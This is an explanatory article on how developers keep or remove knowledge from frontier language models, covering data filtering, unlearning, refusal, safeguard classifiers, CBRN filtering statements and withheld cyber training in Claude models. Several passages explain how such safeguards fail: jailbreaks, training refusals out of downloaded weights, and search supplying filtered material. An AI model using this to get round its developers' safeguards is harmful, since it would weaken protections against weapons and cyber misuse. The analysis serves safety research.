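# Deliberate removal of knowledge from released frontier language models

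## What it means for a model to lack knowledge

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Anything it can tell a user without looking it up comes from its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Every model has gaps in its knowledge. Many exist because of what the training text happened to contain, and many more because the model's size is limited. Some are deliberate, because the developer (the company or group that built the model) kept certain knowledge out or tried to remove it before release. Deliberate gaps are hardest to tell from the rest in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the companies behind them publish little about their training data.

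It is hard to tell whether a model lacks a fact or only fails to state it. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of a test of factual recall, includes a sample question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's football World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, who scored both Dutch goals in that quarter-final. A model that doesn't produce his name may never have encountered it in training, or may have learned it and then lost it. It may also still hold the name but be unable to retrieve it, or have learned not to give it.

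### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model learns facts from text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The text is an enormous collection, much of it from the web. At each step, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the words that actually came next a little more probable. For example, after training on a few reports of a match in which Weghorst scored the Dutch equaliser, the model is slightly more likely to produce his name after a phrase about that goal.

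Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model gains and loses facts during training in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose makers publish its intermediate versions and its data, and added passages about invented things such as the fortieth government of Mars. They showed the model some passages once and others ten times, a hundred training steps apart. Each exposure quickly raised the probability of the right words, but much of the gain faded as training continued on other text. On this account, a model retains a fact if it is exposed to it again before the effect of the last exposure has worn off, which would explain why models do badly on facts that few pages mention. The version with seven billion parameters also gained more from each exposure than the version with one billion. Newspapers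 all over the world reported Weghorst's goals, so they are among the sporting facts a model is least likely to lose.

A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the article's own text up to the missing words and checking whether it could supply them. They tested recall by asking plain questions in different wordings and in both directions (who scored in this match, and which match did this man score in). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer at once and 11–12% when they could reason first. Recall failed most often for rare facts. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia as training text, so models have probably stored a smaller share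 of the facts in more obscure material.

A single answer is a poor guide to knowledge for another reason: a model may give a different one next time. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore proposed a definition that looks at how the model ranks many possible answers. Take a question, pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and count:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

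If a model rates "Weghorst" above three of four other Dutch players, K is 0.75. Full knowledge of the fact means K = 1. The scores can come from the probabilities the model gives to its own words, or from a small classifier that reads its internal states. Gekhman and colleagues tried both on three open-weight models. The classifier's scores showed more knowledge than any measure based on the model's outputs. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% to 57% across the models. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts, so repeated failure to give an answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

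### What post-training and search change

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and rewards for the responses the developer prefers. The model usually also learns refusal, the habit of declining to answer, at this stage.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared small open models before and after post-training. To find where a model stores a fact, they ran it on a true statement (Paris is in France) and a false one (Seattle is in France). They then copied internal values from the true run into the false one, one position at a time, and noted where this moved the output from "false" towards "true". For Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these positions before and after post-training were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The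 internal direction associated with refusal did change. The study tested simple facts in models much smaller than frontier models, but its results suggest that ordinary post-training changes a model's outputs far more than where it stores what it has learned.

A model with a search tool can answer questions whose answers are not stored in its weights. It can fetch a match report into its prompt, the text it is responding to, and find Weghorst's name there. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up OpenAI's test and found that models with tools scored almost perfectly on it. From memory alone, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% right. The same difference appears when developers deliberately leave knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a model trained on text without certain biology. It did little better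 than chance on questions from memory, but nearly as well as an unfiltered model once the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Researchers who want to know what the weights hold therefore ask closed-book questions, with no search or other tools. A gap found this way may never affect a user whose product searches by default.

### Ways for knowledge to go missing

Pretraining data filtering is the earliest intervention. The developer removes documents or passages from the training text so that the model never learns their contents. To keep Weghorst's goals out, a filter would have to catch the match reports, the player's biography, the histories of the tournament and many passing mentions. Catching them all keeps the fact out of the weights, but the model still learns it, perhaps faintly, if the filter misses enough of them.

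An early training cutoff has the same effect as filtering the training data, though no one chooses what to leave out. A model whose training text ends in November 2022 lacks knowledge of Wout Weghorst's goals against Argentina that December as completely as a model trained on later text with every mention of them removed.

A smaller model retains less of the reports, even though they are in its training text. In Google's Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had failed to store fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A model of a given size can hold only so much, and rare facts are the most likely to be lost. A small model might retain Weghorst's name but not the name of the scorer in a second-division match. A fact lost this way is either absent from the weights or stored too weakly to be of use.

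Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a fact from the weights after the model has learned it. Here, it would train the model away from Weghorst's name while trying to preserve the rest of its football knowledge and everything else it has learned. It is disputed whether unlearning removes the name from the weights or only prevents the model from retrieving it.

Refusal withholds the name without removing it from the model. A safeguard classifier, a separate detector that blocks or reroutes requests or answers while the model is in use, also leaves the name in place. The main model may even have written "Weghorst" before the detector stops the reply. EleutherAI points out that this kind of suppression can work only where users reach the model through channels the developer monitors. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusal away and doesn't have to run the classifier.

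Withholding training means leaving out tasks that would teach a skill. It doesn't remove the model's knowledge that Weghorst scored, which came from pretraining, but it can deprive the model of practice. That Weghorst scored is a fact, a single statement that can be written on a page and found by a search. Working out from raw match data which goals came from open play is a skill, a procedure that has to succeed on matches the model has never seen. If a developer never trains a model on such exercises, the released model may have all the relevant facts and still do the job badly. The skill is then missing from the weights, or present only as far as general training developed it.

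Skills are also harder to remove than facts such as names without harming other abilities. A filter can look for a name, but the ability to find a security flaw in a program depends largely on the ability to program, which developers want to keep. Search makes up for a missing name more easily than for a missing skill.

### Silence, ignorance and intent

People discussing removed knowledge often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the model does not answer, that it does not know, and that its developer intended it not to know.

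A transcript can show that a model did not answer a question on one occasion, but not whether its weights contain the answer. To support the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, a tester has to reword the question, ask it in reverse, offer a choice of answers and allow time for reasoning. With an open-weight model, the tester can also examine the internal states or measure how quickly a little retraining restores the fact. Each test that fails to find the knowledge makes its absence more likely but does not prove it.

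Testing a model on Weghorst cannot directly show whether its developer intended it to lack that knowledge. The evidence has to come from what developers say and write, or from a pattern of gaps that model size and training dates would not produce. Intent and ignorance can also occur separately. A model with a 2022 cutoff doesn't know about the match, even though nobody intended that. A developer might also try to filter out football and fail, leaving a model that can still name the scorer. Training a model to refuse shows that the developer didn't want it to say something, which is a weaker aim than wanting it not to know.

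### What SimpleQA and WMDP measure

Much of the evidence about what knowledge models contain comes from two benchmarks, whose scores mean different things. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that should not change over time. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, so the set leans towards obscure facts. Every question was answerable by the end of 2023, so a model's training cutoff can explain a missed question only if it falls before then. Wei and colleagues estimate the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%.

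An automatic grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" incorrect, while a reply that ends "please browse the internet yourself" counts as not attempted. The percentage correct therefore depends on what a model has stored, what it can recall and how willing it is to guess. In the 2025 results of Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted 97% of the questions in the cleaned-up version and got 34.4% of the whole set right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% and got 19.2% of the whole set right. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 54.1% right and GPT-4o 35.5%. Claude's lower total doesn't prove that it had stored less, because it may have known answers that it didn't give. Caution can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, since both attempted about 99% of the original questions. Wei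 and colleagues recorded 38.2% correct for GPT-4o and 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

A model may also miss a SimpleQA question because the answer was never in its training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes this less likely with a closed-book test whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which models have very probably been trained on.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests for knowledge that a developer might have reason to remove. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are proxies that cover the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and closely related topics, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard.

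Each question has four options, so the baseline for blind guessing is 25%. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions, which would mean it knew about 54% of the answers. Chance alone can shift a score on 1,273 questions by about a percentage point, so 26% is consistent with pure guessing, while 30% suggests some knowledge. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, because a model must be able to recognise the right option to avoid it reliably.

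Multiple-choice questions test recognition, which is easier than recall, so a score near chance is better evidence of ignorance than a blank on SimpleQA. Li and colleagues also used the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so a habit of refusing in words does not interfere with the test. The inference is still imperfect, because the wording of some questions may reveal the answer, and a model can fail on multiple choice while retaining traces that an internal probe would detect. A model with a high score is also not necessarily dangerous, because it may lack the skill to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

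### Why a developer might want a gap

Safety is the reason developers and researchers discuss most openly for removing knowledge about weapons. Users can use prompts to get past a model's refusals, which is called jailbreaking, but even a jailbroken model is little help with a subject it lacks knowledge about.

A model can have gaps in its knowledge because of cost, even if its developer had no wish to hide anything. Each extra parameter makes a model more expensive to train and run, and smaller models retain less of their training data.

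Developers have product reasons to care less about how much a model memorizes. If the product can search, training the model to recite football results may be of little use, and a model that admits it is unsure may serve users better than one that guesses.

Legal and political pressures target particular people, publishers and subjects. Li and colleagues note that research on unlearning first gained ground as a response to privacy regulation. Copyright holders may also object to the use of their text, and a government may want models to avoid a subject. Publishers can also tell AI companies' web crawlers not to use their pages for training. When Haas and colleagues dropped the SimpleQA questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that use such controls, they removed 809 of the remaining 2,664. A model would still learn about Weghorst's goals however many publishers opted out, but it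 might not learn a fact that only two or three websites carry. From outside, its failure to supply that fact would look the same as a removal for safety.

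## What developers say about filtering chemical and biological knowledge

A developer's statement that it removed material is the most direct evidence that a gap in a model's knowledge is deliberate. Such statements tend to be short when they concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI has acknowledged filtering CBRN text out of GPT-4o's pretraining data. An Anthropic employee has explained why the company looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and chose another method. The Chinese company Moonshot has published more detail than either, but about hacking.

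### OpenAI's filters for GPT-4o

In the model card (published description) for an open-weight model, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had filtered the model's pretraining data for harmful content "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the full sentence, which singles out hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

That is enough to establish intent for GPT-4o, since OpenAI ran filters aimed at CBRN text before the model could learn from it. The company also gave safety as its reason, at least for the open-weight model. But OpenAI doesn't explain there how the filters recognised hazardous documents, how much text they removed, or whether they also removed ordinary virology. Nor does it compare GPT-4o with a version trained on unfiltered text, which would show how much knowledge the filtering removed, or specify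 which later models had the same treatment.

Developers have said more about how dangerous their models might be than about filtering. EleutherAI collected three such statements from 2025. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could, within a few months, reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make CBRN weapons. These judgements are about what a model can do and are weak evidence about its training text. A company might rate a model as high-risk because it had filtered nothing, or because its filter had missed too much. ChatGPT Agent can also browse the web, so its rating depends partly on what it can look up.

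Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter their data: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She attributed their silence to competition and worries about copyright. A company with either motive would stay quiet about its training data whether or not it filtered out weapons knowledge, so silence is weak evidence either way. EleutherAI had just published *Deep Ignorance*, and Biderman wanted to show that developers can examine their training data, contrary to the common claim that there is too much of it.

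### The training-data section of a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, and its training section describes the data in one paragraph. Anthropic lists the sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It covers filtering in one sentence, saying it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Four of the paragraph's seven sentences describe Anthropic's web crawler, which follows website owners' instructions and does not access password-protected pages.

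Deduplication deletes repeated copies of the same text, which changes how often a fact appears in the training data but doesn't target any subject. Classification sorts documents into categories so that the developer can keep some and drop others. It could separate one language from another, spam from ordinary prose, or weapons chemistry from everything else. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic researchers Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find CBRN material and then trained experimental models without it. The word "classification" on Anthropic's card could refer to a filter like this or to one that only removes spam.

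The wording has also barely changed. It appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) repeats it on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages summarising its models, for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, released in September and October 2026. Readers couldn't tell from this sentence whether Anthropic had started or stopped filtering CBRN text during those seventeen months.

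### Why Anthropic relies on classifiers instead

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, gave the fullest explanation of the company's position in a post on X in early 2026. He grants that filtering, unlike other methods, would protect against the misuse of stolen weights as well as jailbreaks.

According to Wei, Anthropic got disappointing results from narrow filters, which removed only information directly about chemical and biological weapons. The filters had fairly small effects on what the models could do in these fields. Wei doesn't explain why. In the online discussion that followed, one participant suggested that a capable model can work out much of the missing material from the general science it still has, but cited no experiment.

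Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei accepts that more research might have improved them, but expected that an effective filter would have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Removing that much would have made the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't convinced that the reduction in weapons risk would justify it.

Wei also objects that a model that can do its own research online relies less on what it learned in training, and expects this to weaken filtering further as models improve. EleutherAI's filtered model gives this objection some support, since it did well once it had the right abstract in its prompt. Wei adds that Anthropic tried filtering "this kind of data as well" and still didn't get enough assurance. It isn't clear from the post whether "this kind of data" means training examples of online research or the pages a model retrieves.

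Wei limits the conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. The balance could differ for text with little legitimate scientific use, or for papers on AI control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage. A November 2026 proposal would filter text about how models are trained and evaluated.

Anthropic chose an alternative, the safeguard classifier. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its staff first divided uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly legitimate but related to the threats in question. They generated artificial requests and answers for each category, then trained separate language models on them to tell the categories apart. These classifiers block a narrow range of harmful material, which at first covered only biological weapons.

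Anthropic says it is concerned with help given over many steps and a long period, and that this system is not meant to stop someone from extracting a single, commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking, which would be of little use to a vaccine laboratory if the model had never learned the biology. Anthropic also aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks when someone finds a new jailbreak, whereas restoring or removing knowledge in the weights would take further training of the main model.

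Classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, and Anthropic reports that outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. They also offer no protection once someone has stolen the weights, so the other half of the same programme is security against theft.

Safeguards can also cause the loss to science that worried Wei. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with broader safeguards than Opus 5, and these limit access to biology research abilities that could do good as well as harm. A scientist they block is, for the moment, no better off than one using a filtered model, although Anthropic can loosen a classifier far more easily than it can teach a filtered model the missing biology.

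### What Wei left unpublished

Kyle O'Brien, a lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that he was glad Wei had shared Anthropic's thinking, but that it was too little evidence to count for or against filtering. Speaking for himself, O'Brien wanted to know how much dangerous capability and how much legitimate neighbouring knowledge the filters had removed, compared with an unfiltered model. Without those two numbers, a reader can't tell whether the method failed or whether it worked but removed more legitimate knowledge than Anthropic would accept.

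Several of O'Brien's questions were about how well Anthropic had done the filtering. A simple list of forbidden words would catch many harmless documents and miss many harmful ones, so a poor result from such a list would be weak evidence about a more careful filter with several stages. O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the documents it removed. In his own experiments, replacing them with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer who skipped that step, or who never gave the model further training on safe material, might overestimate how much filtering damages harmless knowledge.

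He also asked whether Anthropic had used textbook-style multiple-choice tests or longer practical tasks written by experts, and whether it had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones. Cost needn't have prevented small trials, since another participant put the price of training a six-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at about $20,000. A trial of that size wouldn't show how filtering affects a frontier model, and O'Brien said researchers still needed to find out how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

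The one filtering study that Anthropic's researchers had published looked more encouraging than Wei's post, and participants in the discussion asked what had changed. The study and the post may be compatible. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering removed a third of the margin by which a model beat random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities, leaving two thirds in place. A researcher could fairly call this a promising start, while a safeguards team that needs the model to be of no real help to an attacker could call it a small effect. Wei didn't say whether this was the experiment behind the post.

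O'Brien agreed that crude filtering could not easily separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, but he doubted that every user needs the same model. A developer could train one model on filtered data and offer it to more than 99% of users, who would rarely miss the specialised material. It could then continue training a copy on the removed text and give that copy only to registered users, such as working biologists. This would reduce the harm to science that Wei described, but the developer would have to maintain two models and guard the second closely.

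Another participant gave the strongest version of the argument about search. If a model could still find the dangerous material online and reason about it despite a perfect filter, the developer would have to train the model not to do so, or monitor it. If either of those worked, the filter would be unnecessary. This is a serious objection for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. It has less force if monitoring sometimes fails, because with the filter in place, an attacker who got past monitoring would still have to find the material and get the model to use it correctly. The objection doesn't apply to weights that have left the developer's control, since nobody is monitoring them.

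### An unconfirmed report about Claude Opus 4

A commenter in the same discussion claimed, without citing a document, that Anthropic had already applied some CBRN filtering to Claude Opus 4, which Wei's post does not mention. According to the commenter, the filtering was meant to keep the model below the threshold at which the company's policy requires stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but the model did not end up clearly below it.

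In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic writes that it had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. One reason was a trial in which small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set the limit for acceptable risk at 2.8 times and judged the result too close to that limit to be reassuring.

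The card's training-data section doesn't specifically mention this filtering, only the usual deduplication and classification. Its summary of the CBRN results reports "mixed performance on dangerous bioweapons-related knowledge", with better answers than before in some areas and poor ones in other key parts of the process, but doesn't give a cause. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* lists the measures that meet each of Anthropic's requirements for safe deployment, and training-data filtering isn't among them. This omission is only slight evidence against the comment, because the list covers protections around a finished model and filtering would have happened months earlier.

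A partly successful filter would leave a model with patchy knowledge of bioweapons, but so would training text in which the missing details were rare. Refusal is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic used versions without safety training where it had them. But Anthropic gave the model search and research tools for the knowledge tests, so the scores don't measure only what it learned in training. The claim that Anthropic filtered Opus 4's training data is therefore based only on the comment.

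### Open-weight models

O'Brien thought Anthropic's choice was open to reasonable debate only because Claude's weights are closed. The company can watch how people use the model, block requests and improve its classifiers. A developer that publishes its weights loses these controls, so keeping the knowledge out of the model is one of the few protections that still work after release.

By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become less satisfied with this argument. He worried that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic about filtering and that companies were treating it as a complete solution. People who have a model's weights can teach it the missing material or put that material in the prompt. In 2025 he had thought this a minor problem, because the model seemed to add little for someone who already had the documents. Models have since become able to do long stretches of skilled work, so they can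 greatly help even someone who has all the relevant texts. O'Brien still thought filtering was useful, but he wanted open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from learning or using the knowledge later.

Developers can disclose what they filter and why, as Moonshot did when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but kept general coding material. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of what any model can do in cyberattacks.

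The company also published a comparison of the model with and without the removal, which OpenAI's statement about GPT-4o lacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a test in which a model gets three attempts at each task, which is to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still better at these tasks than its predecessor.

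The effect may have been so limited because Moonshot removed the data late in training. Maier explains that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as the earlier Kimi K3, and that the company took the data out of reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage that follows the main pretraining. If so, the model would have kept whatever the base had already learned about security. Moonshot was therefore largely withholding further training, and the result is a poor guide to what filtering from the start would achieve.

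Moonshot may have reduced the model's hacking skills for legal as well as safety reasons. Baptista notes that a week earlier China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find software vulnerabilities, but does not link Moonshot's decision to the proposal. Neither Baptista nor Maier mentions Moonshot removing chemical or biological data from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's reason for reducing hacking skills seems to apply to weapons knowledge too, but that isn't evidence that the company removed any.

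## The case of cyber skills in Claude models

Anthropic decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, but in 2026 it said it had held back hacking skills in some of the Claude models it sells to the general public. These skills are finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws to break in).

### What Anthropic said between April and July

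On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend or run critical software. The company planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models before releasing any model like Mythos Preview more widely.

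Claude Opus 4.7, the first of those models, came out on 16 April. The headline of an article by Bathgate includes Anthropic's remark about the model's training, *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. This means Anthropic tried to reduce the model's cyber capabilities while leaving other abilities, such as ordinary programming, unchanged. The headline also includes the claim that Anthropic "toned down" the model's cyber uses, but the remark doesn't establish this, because the experiment could have failed. In the remark, Anthropic doesn't explain what it tried or how much difference it made.

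Anthropic's account had changed by July, when the company wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8, released in May. Anthropic adds in the Opus 5 system card that any cyber skill the model has "likely reflects general capability gains rather than targeted training".

In June, Anthropic had said something similar about Claude Sonnet 5, from its cheaper range, calling it "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities". This is weaker evidence of a deliberate gap, because Anthropic may simply have had no reason to optimise the model for hacking. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic says outright that the gap is intentional.

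### Reducing a skill and declining to teach it

Reducing a skill means suppressing something the model has learned or would otherwise learn, for instance through further training. This risks making the model worse at ordinary programming too. A developer who only leaves out exercises, such as attacks on practice systems, avoids that risk but has little control over how much hacking ability the model picks up from the rest of its training.

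Leaving out cyber exercises is one conceivable way to "differentially reduce" hacking ability, so the April and July statements might describe overlapping practices, but neither makes clear whether they do.

Both statements are about skills more than facts. Neither mentions removing computer security writing from the pretraining text, so these models were probably trained on plenty of it. Most of the tests in Anthropic's system cards also supply the relevant facts. In ExploitBench, a model gets a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build a working attack. In a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser, it gets a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. A model that fails these tests can't do the task even with most of the information it needs. By contrast, WMDP's multiple-choice cyber questions,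 which researchers use to test unlearning, only require a model to pick the right answer.

### Opus 4.7 and its neighbours

CyberGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on it and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Opus 4.6 is a better baseline than Mythos Preview for measuring how much the experiment on Opus 4.7 reduced its cyber skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's system cards at length, concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the two Opus models have similar cyber ability. If so, Opus 4.6 was already well behind Mythos Preview, and the experiment can't explain most of the ten-point gap.

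The comparison with Opus 4.6 offers some evidence that the reduction worked. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement in advanced software engineering, yet its cyber ability barely changed. A successful differential reduction would produce that pattern, but so would programming gains that came from practice on other kinds of work and didn't carry over to security. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing what Anthropic did.

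The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the same models on expert-level hacking exercises. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the average success rates were 48.6% for Opus 4.7, 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, Opus 4.7 scored higher than GPT-5.4, which got 66.3%. The gap of about four points between them in the AISI's exercises may be mostly noise, since a gap of nearly three points between Mythos Preview and another OpenAI model was within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was still about as good at hacking as a leading competitor, whatever Anthropic did to it.

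### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

By July Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because the best models were scoring too close to its maximum, so it can't be used to track later Opus models. The Opus 5 card uses newer tests to compare the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards off, so blocked requests don't explain the differences in scores.

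| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a security-relevant crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts ending in a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: share of the stages of an attack completed | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
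| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is the best of these tests for separating the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. The model gets about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where the flaws are. It earns a fifth of a point for causing a memory-safety crash and a full point for taking control of what the program does next. Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it produced 4 complete exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

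Those numbers are small, and the Firefox test gives firmer evidence about exploitation. Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. Anthropic also cites this test to show that the two models are nearly equal at finding vulnerabilities, but it is doubtful evidence for that because the model starts from crashes that someone else has found. The test gives partial credit for the early stages of exploitation.

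Anthropic says it withheld cyber training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Opus 5 scored 70% on ExploitBench, about the same as the 69% that The Decoder reports for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected defenders in April. Less than four months later, Anthropic was selling Opus 5 to anyone, though with classifiers to block exploit writing. Withholding the training may have slowed the growth of the skill, but it didn't stop it.

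The AISI found even less of a gap in its own tests of Opus 5, judging an early version to be about as capable as Mythos 5. The institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model starts with a foothold and has to reach a goal such as stealing data. Opus 5 completed one range in 8 of 10 attempts. On a harder one, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps there than the Mythos models.

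These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may need to do less exploit writing, at which Opus 5 is weaker. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Anthropic used only nine of the test's challenges, so that result is less certain than the Firefox result.

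### The missing comparison

Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version that had kept the cyber training data. Anthropic published no otherwise identical version of Opus 4.7 without the cyber reduction, and its tests of Opus 5 compare it with a different model.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 probably differ in many ways besides cyber training. Mythos 5 costs twice as much to use, which suggests but doesn't prove that it is a larger model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't adjust for them. The scores also don't show how much cyber training Mythos 5 had, and if it had little or none, its lead must come from something else.

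Opus 5 outperforms Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes software engineering. This is the best evidence that withholding made a difference, because a model that was simply weaker would normally be behind in both ordinary programming and exploits.

But there is another explanation for that pattern. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the model's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Writing an exploit can be long and complex, so Mythos 5 might have led on it even if Opus 5 had received the same cyber training. Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biology research, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention withholding biology training. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* attributes the model's weaker cyber offence "in part" to the missing training, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

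### Opus 5.5 and the November models

The gap in cyber skills between the Opus and Mythos models lasted about two months. On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later, and Anthropic reported that it met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic also withheld cyber training from Opus 5.5. Its summary of the Opus 5 card describes the model's training before giving the cyber results, while the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 covers scores and safeguards but not training. Anthropic may have started training Opus models on cyber tasks, or it may have kept withholding that training while general progress closed the gap. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many other evaluations, so general progress could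 explain its cyber scores. But Opus 5 had also caught up with the larger Mythos models on many tasks and still lagged on exploits. That makes a change in training slightly more likely, though the evidence is weak.

The cheaper models also improved quickly. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench in the summer. By late September, Anthropic considered Sonnet 5.5 comparable to Opus 5 in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*).

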